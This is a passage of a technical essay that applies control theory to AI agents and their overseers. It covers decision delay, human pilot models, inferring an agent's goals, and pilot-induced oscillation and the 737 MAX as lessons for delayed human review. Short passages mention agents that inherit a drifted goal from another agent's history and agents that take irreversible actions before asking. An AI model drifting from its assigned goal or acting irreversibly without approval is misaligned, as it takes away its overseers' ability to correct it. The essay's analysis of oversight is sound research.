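This delay limits how strongly the agent can correct an error. Take a room that behaves like K/s, so that the temperature integrates the heater setting. The agent gets a reading every 10 seconds, takes 10 seconds to choose a setting, and the harness then holds that setting for 10 seconds while the agent chooses the next. Let x[k] be the error at reading k, and let each action remove a share g of the error that the agent saw:

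x[k+2] = x[k+1] − g · x[k]

The action between readings k+1 and k+2 depends on x[k] because that was the latest reading when the agent began to choose. If the error starts at one degree, it develops like this:

| g | 0 s | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | 40 s | 50 s | 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
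| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 |

To find the exact limits, try a solution in which each error is z times the one before. This gives

z² − z + g = 0

The error dies away only if both solutions for z are smaller than 1 in size. A negative g pushes the temperature the wrong way. When g is between 0 and ¼, both solutions lie between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks without oscillating. When g is above ¼, the solutions are complex numbers of size √g, so the error oscillates, and the oscillations shrink only if g is below 1. So the loop is stable only for g between 0 and 1. Since each action lasts 10 seconds, the agent must correct less than 0.1 of the error per second.

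This agent should resemble a continuous controller with a delay of 10 + 5 = 15 seconds, by the formula for effective delay. The maximum correction is then 0.105 per second, from the limit τωc = π/2.

| | Agent with 10-second decisions | Continuous controller, 15-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest correction without swinging | 0.025 per second | 0.0245 per second |
| Stability limit | 0.100 per second | 0.105 per second |
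| Period of the swing at the limit | 60 s | 60 s |

The agent makes only six decisions a minute, yet a continuous model predicts its stability to within 5 per cent, so an engineer could use that model to choose a safe gain. The model would be poor at predicting how the agent responds to fast disturbances. If a vent warms and cools the room every 12 seconds, readings taken every 10 seconds will show a false wave that repeats every 60 seconds, and the agent would try to correct it as if it were a slow drift. This loop also swings most easily at a period of 60 seconds.

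Like Gawthrop's controller, the agent could use prediction. It knows which setting is now in force, so it can calculate x[k+1] before the reading arrives and base its next action on that. The rule becomes

x[k+2] = (1 − g) · x[k+1]

With g = 1, the next action removes the whole error if the agent knows the heater's strength. If the heater is b times as strong as the agent thinks, the same strategy gives x[k+2] = (1 − b) · x[k], and the swings grow once b exceeds 2. Prediction also can't remove the delay after an unexpected disturbance. If a draught arrives just after a reading, the agent needs 10 seconds to see it and 10 to choose a response, and the correction takes another 10.

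The harness can provide the other parts of Gawthrop's design. It could prompt the model for a short schedule of settings, rather than one setting to hold, and for a forecast of the resulting temperatures. It would then call the model again only when the room's temperature differed from the forecast by, say, 0.3 degrees. This would mean fewer calls in quiet periods and an earlier call when the forecast fails, though each new decision would still take 10 seconds.

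### Slowing the world down

In *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) measured how much slow decisions reduce agents' performance by changing the speed of the games they played. They tested agents on 100 small video games, which the agents saw through screenshots and played with a mouse and keyboard. In one, the agent has to enter a code by clicking keys that keep moving. Coding agents wrote the games, and other agents checked them for shortcuts, such as motion so regular that a player could work out a solution in advance. An agent therefore couldn't rely on the practised, precognitive control that lets people follow a sine wave without a lag.

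Agents often took more than 10 seconds to choose an action. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the hardest level, using its highest reasoning setting, and how much game time passes during a 10-second reply:

| Speed of the game | Game time during a 10-second reply | Games passed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 s | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 s | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 0.6 s | 48% |
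| 64 times slower | 0.16 s | 57% |
| Paused while the model replies | none | 75% |

The games and the model were the same in every row, so most of the model's failures at normal speed came from being too slow. One of the study's two authors, also seeing the games for the first time, passed 9 out of 20 at normal speed.

When the game runs 64 times slower, a 10-second reply takes up about as much game time as a practised pilot's delay with K/s, yet the model still did 18 points worse than when the game paused. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks stay difficult as long as anything keeps moving. Longer replies may also contribute, because a minute of reasoning still takes up nearly a second of game time at that speed.

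A better decision does not always help a controller if it arrives later. Raising the reasoning setting from low to the highest increased the pass rate from 58 to 75 per cent in the paused games, but only from 8 to 9 per cent at normal speed.

### When the agent writes the controller

Aggarwal and Welleck also ran the games at normal speed with a tool that let the models write and run code. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 9 to 31 per cent. In the moving-keyboard game, it wrote a script that monitored the screen between the model's replies, found each key by matching its image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds.

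Once the script is running, it controls the fast loop, and the model's role is to design it. A delay measured from the model's own clicks would be about 10 seconds, while the script's is 0.2 seconds. By the limit τωc = π/2, the script could make corrections 50 times faster and remain stable. An engineer who had modelled the agent from its own clicks would wrongly conclude that it could not do the task. The engineer would also overlook the new risk that a badly designed script could make hundreds of wrong clicks before the model's next reply.

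The script may suit the older methods. It is a fixed program, so an engineer can read it, feed it test signals and, if its response is graded, measure a describing function. The model's part is harder to describe this way, because the model now outputs program text, which has no gain or phase. An engineer would need to know what kinds of script the model writes, how it tests them, and when it replaces one. This is a second reason to withhold the code tool in the simulated-room experiment, since some runs might otherwise measure the model and others a thermostat it had written.

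Scripts did not remove the whole handicap, since 31 per cent is still far below the 75 per cent for paused games. Scripts are also hard to write when a program can't reliably extract the important information from the screen. Weaker models gained less from scripts, and GPT-6 Luna went only from 1 to 5 per cent.

The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* gives equations for its more restricted arrangement, in which the language model only resets the parameters θ of a conventional controller:

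θ(tk) = Λ(data and context at tk)

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tk)) until the next successful call

Λ is the language model, tk is the time of a call, x is the current state, and κ is the fast control law that produces the action u. For the thermostat agent, κ could be an ordinary thermostat, with θ as its target temperature and gain. The thermostat keeps responding to the room while the model runs. Between calls, the harness now holds a rule for responding to errors instead of a single heater setting.

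The survey treats the language model's shortcomings as problems that engineers already know from control over unreliable networks:

| Problem with the language model | Counterpart in networked control |
|---|---|
| The reply takes time | a delay |
| The call fails or times out | a lost message, so the old parameters stay in force |
| The reply can express only certain values | rounding |
| The reply is plausible but wrong | a disturbance of limited size |

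If the fast loop is stable and model errors are bounded, at least in probability, the system should stay within some distance of its goal. That distance grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls. The survey describes this as "a design template, not a theorem", because designers must show that the assumptions hold in each application.

The argument assumes a limit in probability, which still allows an occasional very bad reply, and the fast loop keeps using that reply's parameters until the next reply arrives. If a bad gain makes the error double every 2 seconds and the next reply comes after 20 seconds, the error will have grown about a thousandfold. The argument also assumes that a small error in the parameters causes only a small error in the action. This is reasonable for a target temperature but not for a script, where changing one character can reverse the direction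 of every correction.

An engineer can meet both assumptions for a thermostat by limiting what the model may set. If the room behaves like K/s and the thermostat has a delay of one second, a harness that rejects any correction rate above 0.5 per second guarantees a phase margin of at least 61 degrees, whatever the model writes. If the model can write the whole controller, limiting a single number can't guarantee that margin, so the harness would have to test each new script before letting it run the heater.

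## Describing an operator by its goal and internal model

A describing function records how an operator responded under one set of conditions. David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison, engineers at the American research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, tried to calculate the response instead. Their optimal control model, presented in 1970, starts from the operator's goal and limits, such as a reaction delay, and works out the best control law under those limits.

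The reason for this approach is that motivated people who can see their results change what they do until they perform better, as Baron explains in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control*. A well-trained operator should therefore perform nearly as well as human limits allow. The rival crossover model describes the control loop that results from this adaptation but has no explicit goal.

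### The parts of the model

Kleinman and Baron (1971), in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory*, write the controlled element as

dx/dt = A·x + b·u + w

where x is its state (position and speed, for example), u is the control action and w is a random disturbance. A and b describe how the element responds. The display shows some of these quantities, written y, and the operator perceives a late and noisy copy:

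perceived y(t) = y(t − τ) + v(t − τ)

Here τ is the delay and v is the observation noise. Kleinman and Baron assume that a person watching a moving dot can perceive the error and its rate of change but not its acceleration.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then estimates the state. Like the observer in Gawthrop's intermittent controller, it corrects an internal model's estimate whenever a measurement differs from the model's prediction. For a quantity that drifts at random, the best correction rate is √(W/V), where W is the power of the drift and V the power of the noise. If a blurred display quadruples the noise power, the operator should halve the correction rate and so rely more on the internal model.

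This estimate is still τ seconds old. A predictor updates it by running the internal model forward with the control actions taken during those τ seconds. If the dot was 1 centimetre from the mark 0.15 seconds ago, and the stick has been moving it towards the mark at 2 centimetres a second, the best guess is that it is now 0.7 centimetres away.

The operator's goal is to minimise a cost. For a task with one error e, it is

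J = average of [e² + r·u² + g·(du/dt)²]

where r and g say how much large and fast control movements matter compared with error. The control law that minimises J multiplies the estimated state x̂ by fixed gains λ and smooths the result:

τN · du/dt + u = −λ·x̂ + vm

The minus sign means that the action opposes the error. The lag τN depends on g, since an operator who avoids fast movements responds more slowly. The last term, vm, is motor noise, the difference between the intended movement and the actual one. Kleinman and Baron had to include it because a filter with an exact record of every control action could calculate some states perfectly, which no person can do.

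| Limit | Usual value |
|---|---|
| Delay τ | 0.15 to 0.25 seconds |
| Lag τN | about 0.1 seconds |
| Observation noise | −20 decibels: in each radian per second of bandwidth, 1% of the observed signal's variance |
| Motor noise | −25 decibels: the same measure, about 0.3% of the command's variance |

Both noises grow with the signals, as pilots' remnant does. The signals also depend on the noise, so the analyst repeats the calculation until the two are consistent.

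### A new machine, a new control law

In Kleinman and Baron's tracking tasks, r is zero. Without noise and delay, the minimisation then has an exact solution. With g chosen to give a lag of 0.1 seconds, the best commands against the error are:

| Controlled element | Commanded action |
|---|---|
| K/s | (5/K) · e |
| K/s² | (12.5/K) · (e + 0.4 · rate of change of e) |

The command for a K/s² machine includes the rate of change, as pilots' responses do. The engineer changes only the equation for the machine, and the new control law follows from it. A transfer function fitted to an operator controlling a K/s machine has no term for the rate of change, so it would make the K/s² loop unstable.

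McRuer and Krendel's adjustment rules also predict that pilots will respond to the rate of change. But those rules came from tasks with one display and one control, and Kleinman and Baron say that extending them to several connected loops took intuition and "artistry". The optimal control calculation, by contrast, has the same form no matter how many quantities the pilot has to watch.

### How well the predictions held up

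Kleinman and Baron compared the model with the average results of three or four people in each of three tracking tasks. The subjects' instructions were to minimise the mean-square error. Baron adds two tasks in which people steadied a simulated high-performance aircraft:

| Task | Mean-square error, measured | Predicted | Mean-square control, measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
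| K/s | 0.13 | 0.12 | 4.2 | 3.83 |
| K/s² | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Aircraft pitch | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |
| Aircraft roll | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.080 | 0.086 |

The largest discrepancy is about 13 per cent. In the first three tasks, the model also reproduced the describing functions and the remnant closely.

These results were partly fitted. Kleinman and Baron used the same noise levels for all three tracking tasks but set the delay to 0.15 seconds for K and K/s and 0.21 for K/s². They also chose a lag of 0.08 seconds for K/s because it fitted slightly better than 0.1. Pilots do take longer to respond with K/s², but the model takes that extra delay as an input and doesn't explain it.

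Later tests were harder. With nearly the same pilot settings, the model predicted how accurately people would hold a simulated aircraft in a hover, usually to within one standard deviation of the data. In a study of landings on short runways, Kleinman and a colleague made their predictions before comparing them with the test data, and Baron calls the agreement very good. Baron helped to build the model, so he isn't neutral, but predictions made in advance are much better evidence than a fit to existing data. Engineers were still working on the model two decades later. *Modified Optimal Control Pilot Model for Computer-Aided Design and Analysis* (Davidson and Schmidt, 1992) presents a version that accepts the same inputs.

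One experiment shows a weakness of any argument from optimality. People tracked four dots at once, looking directly at one and seeing the others in their peripheral vision. The model predicted a total error of 4.2, and the measured total was 4.1. But for the dot in direct view, it predicted 0.49 and the measured error was 0.27. Baron explains that shifting attention between the dots hardly changed the total, so people had little reason to find the exact optimum. Where many strategies are almost equally good, an analyst who knows the goal still can't tell which one a person will use.

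### The settings and the internal model

MIT OpenCourseWare warns that analysts have to adjust several parameters to fit the data. In the K/s task there are five (the delay, the lag, two observation noises and the motor noise), while the crossover model has two. With five, a good fit to a single describing function would be weak evidence for the model. The defence is that analysts can choose the values before the experiment and that the values barely change from task to task. Baron's evidence supports this for the noise levels, but less so for the delay.

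The assumption of a perfect internal model is more doubtful. The filter and predictor use the true A and b and the true disturbance statistics. Baron concedes that this assumption suits trained operators but causes trouble with beginners. It would also fail for the pilot whose stability system has just broken, because that pilot's internal model still describes the old aircraft. According to Kleinman and Baron, motor noise can partly represent the effects of an inaccurate internal model. However, random noise is a poor way to represent a consistent mistake about how the aircraft responds.

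*Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction* (Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna, 2022) reviews the separate question of whether people have internal models at all. In one experiment, people could estimate where their hand was without seeing it, even when an outside force disturbed their arm. This suggests that the nervous system simulates the arm's movement.

In a rival theory, the brain needs no such simulation. Muscles behave somewhat like springs, so the brain could move a limb by setting a series of resting positions and letting the muscles pull it to each one. Fast movements would then require stiff muscles, but experimenters have measured fairly low stiffness in well-trained people, which favours internal models. The optimal control model's success is still only indirect evidence for them. Baron says nobody intended the model as a copy of the operator's internal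 structure.

### Two goals that produce the same behaviour

Inferring an operator's goal from its behaviour is harder. Wierenga (1968), who built a similar model in *The Human Operator as an Optimal Filter and Optimal Controller*, wrote that nobody knows which cost function an operator uses. In *Survey of Human Operator Modeling Techniques for Measurement Applications*, Knoop (1978) still considered this the model's more serious problem.

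The thermostat agent shows why. Let x be the temperature error and u the heater setting, measured from the level that balances the heat loss. The room responds as dx/dt = b·u, with b = 1 degree per hour for each unit of heating. Consider two possible goals:

- The agent wants comfort and dislikes using the heater or cooler hard. Its cost is the total over time of x² + 4u².
- The agent wants comfort and dislikes sudden changes in temperature. Its cost is the total over time of x² + 4(dx/dt)².

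If the agent uses the rule u = −k·x, an initial error x₀ shrinks as x₀·e^(−kbt). Adding up each cost over time gives

effort cost = x₀² · (1 + 4k²) / (2kb)

steadiness cost = x₀² · (1 + 4k²b²) / (2kb)

With b = 1, the two expressions are identical, and both are smallest at k = 0.5. However long an analyst watches the agent in this room, its behaviour can't reveal which goal it has. The costs no longer agree when the heater is twice as strong:

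| Goal | Best gain k, original heater | Best gain k, double power | Speed of correction, double power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid effort | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 per hour |
| Avoid sudden changes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 per hour |

Changing the controlled element can therefore narrow the choice. It can't settle everything, since multiplying an entire cost by ten never changes the behaviour.

It also helps to measure the operator's limits in advance, because a limit can be mistaken for a preference. Kleinman and Baron say the weight g may reflect either a pilot's choice to avoid fast movements or the muscles' inability to make them. In the K/s calculation, doubling the machine's gain halves the operator's best gain if the lag τN is fixed, but lowers it by only 29 per cent if g is fixed. Practised pilots do halve their gain, which suggests that the lag is more stable than g. For an AI agent, the harness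 can log the delay, so the analyst doesn't have to infer it from the control law.

Without such restrictions, the approach can explain too much. In an early study that Kleinman and Baron describe, people behaved much like an optimal controller, and the experimenters attributed the differences to people using a slightly different cost function. They may have been right, but an analyst who can revise the goal after every mismatch will rarely be proved wrong, so the revised goal has to predict the results of a new experiment.

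### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways of explaining the same system, by its mechanism (the physical stance) or by its beliefs and goals (the intentional stance). The physical stance is the right one for a planet's orbit, while an animal searching for food is easier to predict with the intentional stance.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. A device is described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. The analyst works out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each description, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the system is an agent. In these terms, a describing function treats the pilot as a device, while the optimal control model treats the pilot as an agent.

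Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a system is a device that always uses a gain of 0.5 or an agent that avoids sudden temperature changes. Data from the original room can't distinguish the two. After the heater's power doubles, the device description predicts a gain of 0.5, while the agent description predicts 0.25. If measured gains scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.1, a measurement of 0.25 is about 23 times as likely under the agent description. An analyst who initially thought the two equally likely would now be 96 per cent sure that the system was an agent.

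The answer depends on which descriptions the analyst includes. An agent that avoids effort would keep its gain at 0.5, so the test would classify it as a device. A device with a built-in rule to halve its gain when the heater is stronger would pass for an agent. The test therefore shows which of the listed descriptions predicts better, but it doesn't show what is inside the system.

Here too, the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. If a reward is the same whatever happens, every behaviour is optimal for it, so it means nothing to say that a system optimises some reward. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose asking whether a system's behaviour is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. They tested the definition in small artificial environments and explored how it might apply to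 language models.

### What a capable agent must know about its world

The optimal control model assumes that the operator has an internal model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have one if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people also use "world model" for video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. This is close to what A, b and the disturbance statistics provide in the pilot model.

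Their proof extracts P from the agent's choices. Suppose that half power has a 35 per cent chance of moving a cool room to a comfortable temperature by the next reading. An investigator gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- Press the green button first, and then have at most k of the next 20 attempts succeed.
- Press the red button first, and then have more than k of them succeed.

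The probability of at most 6 successes is 42 per cent, and the probability of at most 7 is 60 per cent. A perfect agent therefore switches from red to green when k reaches 7, and the investigator learns from the buttons alone that the probability of success is 7/20, or 0.35.

The theorem covers agents that make mistakes. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence, and suppose that for every goal up to that length, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

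√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the limit is 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so a very capable agent can still know almost nothing about rare events.

The proof also requires that the environment has a finite number of states, that it always responds in the same way, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The next state may depend only on the present state and action, and the agent must see the whole state and choose without randomness. Present language-model agents meet these premises unevenly:

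| Premise | Thermostat agent in a simulated room | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of states | yes, if temperatures are rounded | yes in principle, but the number is enormous |
| Unchanging environment | yes | often not, since other people and programs intervene |
| Any state reachable from any other | yes, within the heater's range | no, since some deletions and messages are irreversible |
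| Whole state visible | yes, in a simple room | no |
| No randomness in choices | only if the harness turns sampling off | only if the harness turns sampling off |
| Near-best success at long sequences of goals | would need testing | would need testing |

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these premises. The result still holds for agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could pick a button by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. The result also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, but the goals refer to the real state, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the best agent need not know the underlying world. For example, an agent told to keep a thermometer's reading at 21 degrees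 can succeed without knowing anything about the room if the thermometer is stuck at 21.

The competence premise may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. This suggests that the method can work outside the conditions of the proof, though a test in such a small environment is weak evidence about coding agents.

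Engineers sometimes cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that any successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that a certain kind of controller acts without randomness, and that a controller which always does the same thing would count as a "model". Their own theorem makes stronger assumptions and reaches a stronger conclusion. It doesn't apply to an agent with a single goal, such as the rule u = −0.5·x, which can regulate one room well without containing any information about what the heater does. They also prove that no method can recover the probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even perfectly.

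The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information needed to predict the environment. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. It also doesn't show what the agent wants, because the investigator supplies the goals.

### Acting as if, representing, and keeping a goal

Claims that an AI agent "has a goal" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence:

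| Claim | What would support it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The agent behaves as if it had the goal | the goal predicts its behaviour in a new situation better than a fixed rule does | a cost fitted to behaviour that the analyst has already seen |
| The agent represents the goal | changing the representation inside the model changes the behaviour to match | finding information about the goal inside the model |
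| The goal stays the same across tasks | a goal inferred in one task predicts behaviour in others | consistent behaviour within one task |

The pilot experiments support the first claim but not the second, since Kleinman and Baron note that we can't tell from the model whether a feature of the response comes from the arm muscles or from processes in the head. The third hardly arose, because the experimenters told their subjects what to minimise.

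For language models, most measurements also concern the first claim. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate goal-directedness from ability by measuring how fully a model uses its capabilities when a task requires several of them together. If the thermostat agent can work out the heater's strength from a log when asked, but doesn't do so while controlling the room, its poor control shows a lack of goal-directedness rather than a lack of skill. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and most were not fully goal-directed. Those models are now well over a year old, so the method is more useful than the scores.

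*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines the first two claims together. The agent performed well when the experimenters transformed the environment without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour, which a description based only on the assigned goal would not predict.

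The study also used probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. As Richens and colleagues mention, when a probe succeeds, some of the knowledge may be in the probe and not in the model. A model may also carry information that never affects its behaviour. To show that a representation does affect behaviour, an experimenter has to alter it and check that the behaviour changes accordingly. If a probe finds the target temperature inside the thermostat agent, for example, changing that internal value from 21 to 18 should make the agent let the room cool, even though the target in the prompt is still 21.

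The third claim is the hardest to support for an agent that takes its goals from a prompt, because the agent might act on a goal and represent it in every run, yet have a different goal each time. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, for example, agents often picked up a drifted goal from another agent's history.

An experimenter could test a small version of this in the simulated room. They would measure the agent's gain with the original heater and with the stronger one, infer how it weighs error against effort and sudden changes, and predict its behaviour in the room with the concrete slab. They would then describe the same room as a greenhouse or a wine cellar, without saying how to make that trade-off. If the agent's priorities change with the description, the inferred priorities apply only to that model with that wording, and the analyst would have to measure them again for each new prompt.

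## Consequences for oversight: stability, delay and the limits of a validated model

Stability is a property of the whole control loop, including the overseer, so knowing an agent's control law, or even its goal, is not enough to show that the agent is safe to run. The best-known example in aviation is pilot-induced oscillation (PIO), in which the aircraft works as designed and the pilot is competent, but the two are unstable together, like a bather who keeps overcorrecting the temperature of a shower because a long pipe delays each change.

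### A sound aircraft and a competent pilot

Most of these oscillations are harmless. According to the National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997), pilots often cause them while getting used to a new aircraft, and usually end them by letting go of the stick. They become dangerous when the pilot can't let go, for example close to the ground. They can happen to even the best pilots.

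In a report for NASA, McRuer (1995) proposed the categories that engineers now use:

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| I: linear | the gain or the lag around the loop is too large |
| II: rate-limited | a control surface can't move as fast as the pilot commands, which adds lag |
| III: mode-switching | the aircraft or the pilot changes from one rule to another |

The crossover model covers category I. A pilot on a demanding tracking task typically has a gain margin of about 1.5, so raising the loop gain by half would bring the loop to the edge of instability. In the crossover model, this gain margin corresponds to a phase margin of 30 degrees.

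Rate limiting can use up such a margin suddenly. A control surface follows small commands with hardly any delay. When a command requires it to move faster than it can, it moves at its top speed and falls behind. If the pilot commands a sine wave with twice the largest amplitude the surface can follow, the surface lags by 38 degrees. It also moves less than commanded, which partly offsets the lag's effect on stability. In the National Research Council's worked example, the loop became unstable only if its phase margin was already below 20 degrees.

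The second crash of Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen fighter, at a public display in Stockholm, shows how large the added lag can be. The pilot rolled the aircraft level so aggressively that the control surfaces reached their limits. The effective delay between stick and pitch response rose from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8 seconds. With another 0.2 seconds for the pilot's own delay, the highest stable crossover frequency falls from about 5.2 to 1.6 radians per second. A control law that had been safe could now be far too strong. The pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds, and nobody was hurt.

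The crash of the YF-22, a prototype American fighter, involved both rate limiting and a change of mode. On 25 April 1992, the pilot made two low passes over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base. When he raised the landing gear on the second pass, the flight computer changed how much pitch a given stick movement commanded. Test procedures required the team to turn off thrust vectoring (steering by swivelling the engine nozzles) at low altitude, but they had left it on. Small stick movements therefore had a much larger effect than the designers had intended for low, slow flight.

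At about 40 feet, the aircraft began to pitch up and down every 1.5 seconds, with its tail surfaces moving at their top speed. It hit the runway after four or five swings. The pilot survived and at first thought something had broken, but investigators found no malfunction. They then tried and failed to reproduce the oscillation with pilots in a simulator.

### A fixed pilot in a safety case

Designers can miss a PIO if they analyse the aircraft without the pilot. They can also go wrong by modelling a pilot who always responds in the same way, as Boeing did in its safety assessment of the 737 MAX.

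The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. Faulty sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing made about unintended movements of the controls:

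- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column.
- They would follow the procedure they had memorised.

The assumptions were consistent with federal rules and guidance. Relying on them, Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

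Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer (the horizontal tail surface) as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor. In the real flights, the same fault made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Three crews faced this combination, including the crew of the Lion Air flight just before the one that crashed. They responded differently, and none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

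The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight eventually switched off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer, and landed safely. The flight data suggest that the Ethiopian Airlines crew also switched it off, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. They seem to have switched it back on later. If we assess only whether and when the pilot takes the right action, we can miss the state the aircraft is in by then.

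The assumed response time was also wrong. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and called the condition "catastrophic". The first MCAS input on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would have faced all of it, instead of the less than half faced by one who responded in four. According to CBS News, Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were incorrect.

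After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made a similar assumption. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), which covers a congressional hearing, reports that the agency expected 99 out of 100 crews to follow its new instructions and react within ten seconds. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

Assuming a longer response time would not have fixed the assessment, because the NTSB's main objection was that Boeing had not considered how all the alerts together would affect pilots. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider this combined effect and that the FAA develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses. The same applies to a safety case that relies on a person to stop an AI agent's harmful actions. A test in which a fresh reviewer sees one suspicious request is weak evidence of how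 the same reviewer will perform late in the day, with forty other requests waiting.

### An overseer who is a day behind

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as a control loop in which someone monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, and intervenes. The overseer's delay is the total time these steps take.

Suppose an agent sorts customers' requests and passes some of them to human staff. The overseer wants it to pass on 30 per cent, but it passes on 34. The agent works in six four-hour batches a day, and each review takes 24 hours. After each review, the overseer adjusts the agent's standing instructions in proportion to the error in that batch. The adjustments stay in force, so they add up. If x[k] is the error in batch k, and each correction removes a share g of the error the overseer saw, then

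x[k+1] = x[k] − g · x[k−6]

The overseer overcorrects because of the delay, even though each correction removes only half the error. Seven batches are already complete or under way when the first correction takes effect, and all seven have the same error of four points. The overseer therefore corrects the same error seven times, by two points each time, and the share falls by 14 points instead of four.

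| Size and frequency of corrections | End of day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half the error, six times a day | 34% | 24% | 22% | 50% | 43% |
| 8% of the error, six times a day | 34% | 32% | 31% | 30% | 30% |
| half the error, once a day | 34% | 34% | 32% | 30% | 29% |

In the first row, the share drops as low as 19 per cent on the third day and reaches 57 per cent on the fifth, and the swings keep growing. The loop is stable only if

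g < 2 · sin(π / (4ℓ + 2))

where ℓ is the number of batches by which the corrections lag. With ℓ = 6, the limit is 0.24.

*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) gives limits of 2 with no lag and about 0.285 with a lag of five steps, which agree with this formula. The study also tested language models in such a loop on eight numerical questions. The models transmitted the delayed corrections, some more exactly than others, but their prompt told them to follow the suggested correction, so this is weak evidence about ordinary review.

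The relevant lag is the number of batches the agent completes during a review, not the hours the review takes. If the agent waits for each review before starting the next batch, ℓ is zero, and removing half the error each time is safe. An overseer can also avoid the problem by allowing for corrections that haven't taken effect yet, as a predicting controller does.

This linear sketch leaves out a lot. An agent told to pass on slightly fewer requests may ignore the instruction or stop passing on requests altogether, and two opposite instructions in its context may not cancel out. A sensible overseer would notice the overshoot and change strategy, as pilots do. Many failures, such as a false statement to a customer, have no size or direction on which to base a proportional correction.

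The equation also treats every error as reversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent takes an irreversible action before asking, the human is notified but has no control over it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through the company's public interface appeared irreversible. But that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million, and a correction the next day would have been too late for any of them.

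### How often an overseer has to look

The researcher John Senders applied a result from signal theory to people who monitor instruments. If a signal contains no wave faster than W cycles per second, 2W evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct it. For example, if a room's temperature never swings faster than once every 20 minutes, a reading every ten minutes is enough.

In 1964, Senders reported an experiment in which five students watched four dials with randomly moving pointers for an hour a day over 30 days. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, where W is the pointer's bandwidth in hertz, which was close to the rate the theory predicted. Another group watched six dials, and their rate was 0.18 + 0.61W. By that formula, the second group looked at the slowest dial about 12 times a minute, when four would have been enough, and at the fastest 28 times,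 when they needed 58.

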